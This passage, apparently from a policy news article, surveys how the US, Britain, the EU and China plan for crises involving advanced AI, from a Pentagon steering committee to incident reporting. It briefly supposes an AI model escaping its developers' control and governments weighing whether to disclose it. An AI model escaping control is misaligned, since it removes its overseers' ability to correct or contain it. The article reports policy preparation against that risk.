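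Separately, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee is to examine AI more advanced than today's, including possible routes to AGI, and what it would mean for the armed forces and their adversaries. Its report to Congress is due at the end of January 2027, about two weeks before the Super Intelligence Force's period ends. Harrigan's amendment would have gone further by requiring exercises, written response plans and yearly progress reports.

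Britain has put most of its effort into technical knowledge. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models, often before release, and studies how to make them safer. It gives British officials a source of information besides the companies, something the ministers in the European exercises lacked. But it relies on developers' cooperation and can't block a release. Nguyen wants the American companies' organisation to give the institute a formal way to comment on the organisation's standards.

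The European Union has more legal power over AI developers than Britain has. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Researchers have also proposed a European preparedness report on AGI, which could settle in advance what counts as a national crisis. Officials have had to debate that question during exercises.

China has begun to include AI in its emergency planning. Its national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI security among its concerns, and that April Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. The plan is a general framework for all disasters, so it gives little indication of what officials would do if a Chinese model escaped. Chinese or American officials whose country's model escaped would have to decide whether to tell the other government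 before they understood the problem themselves.
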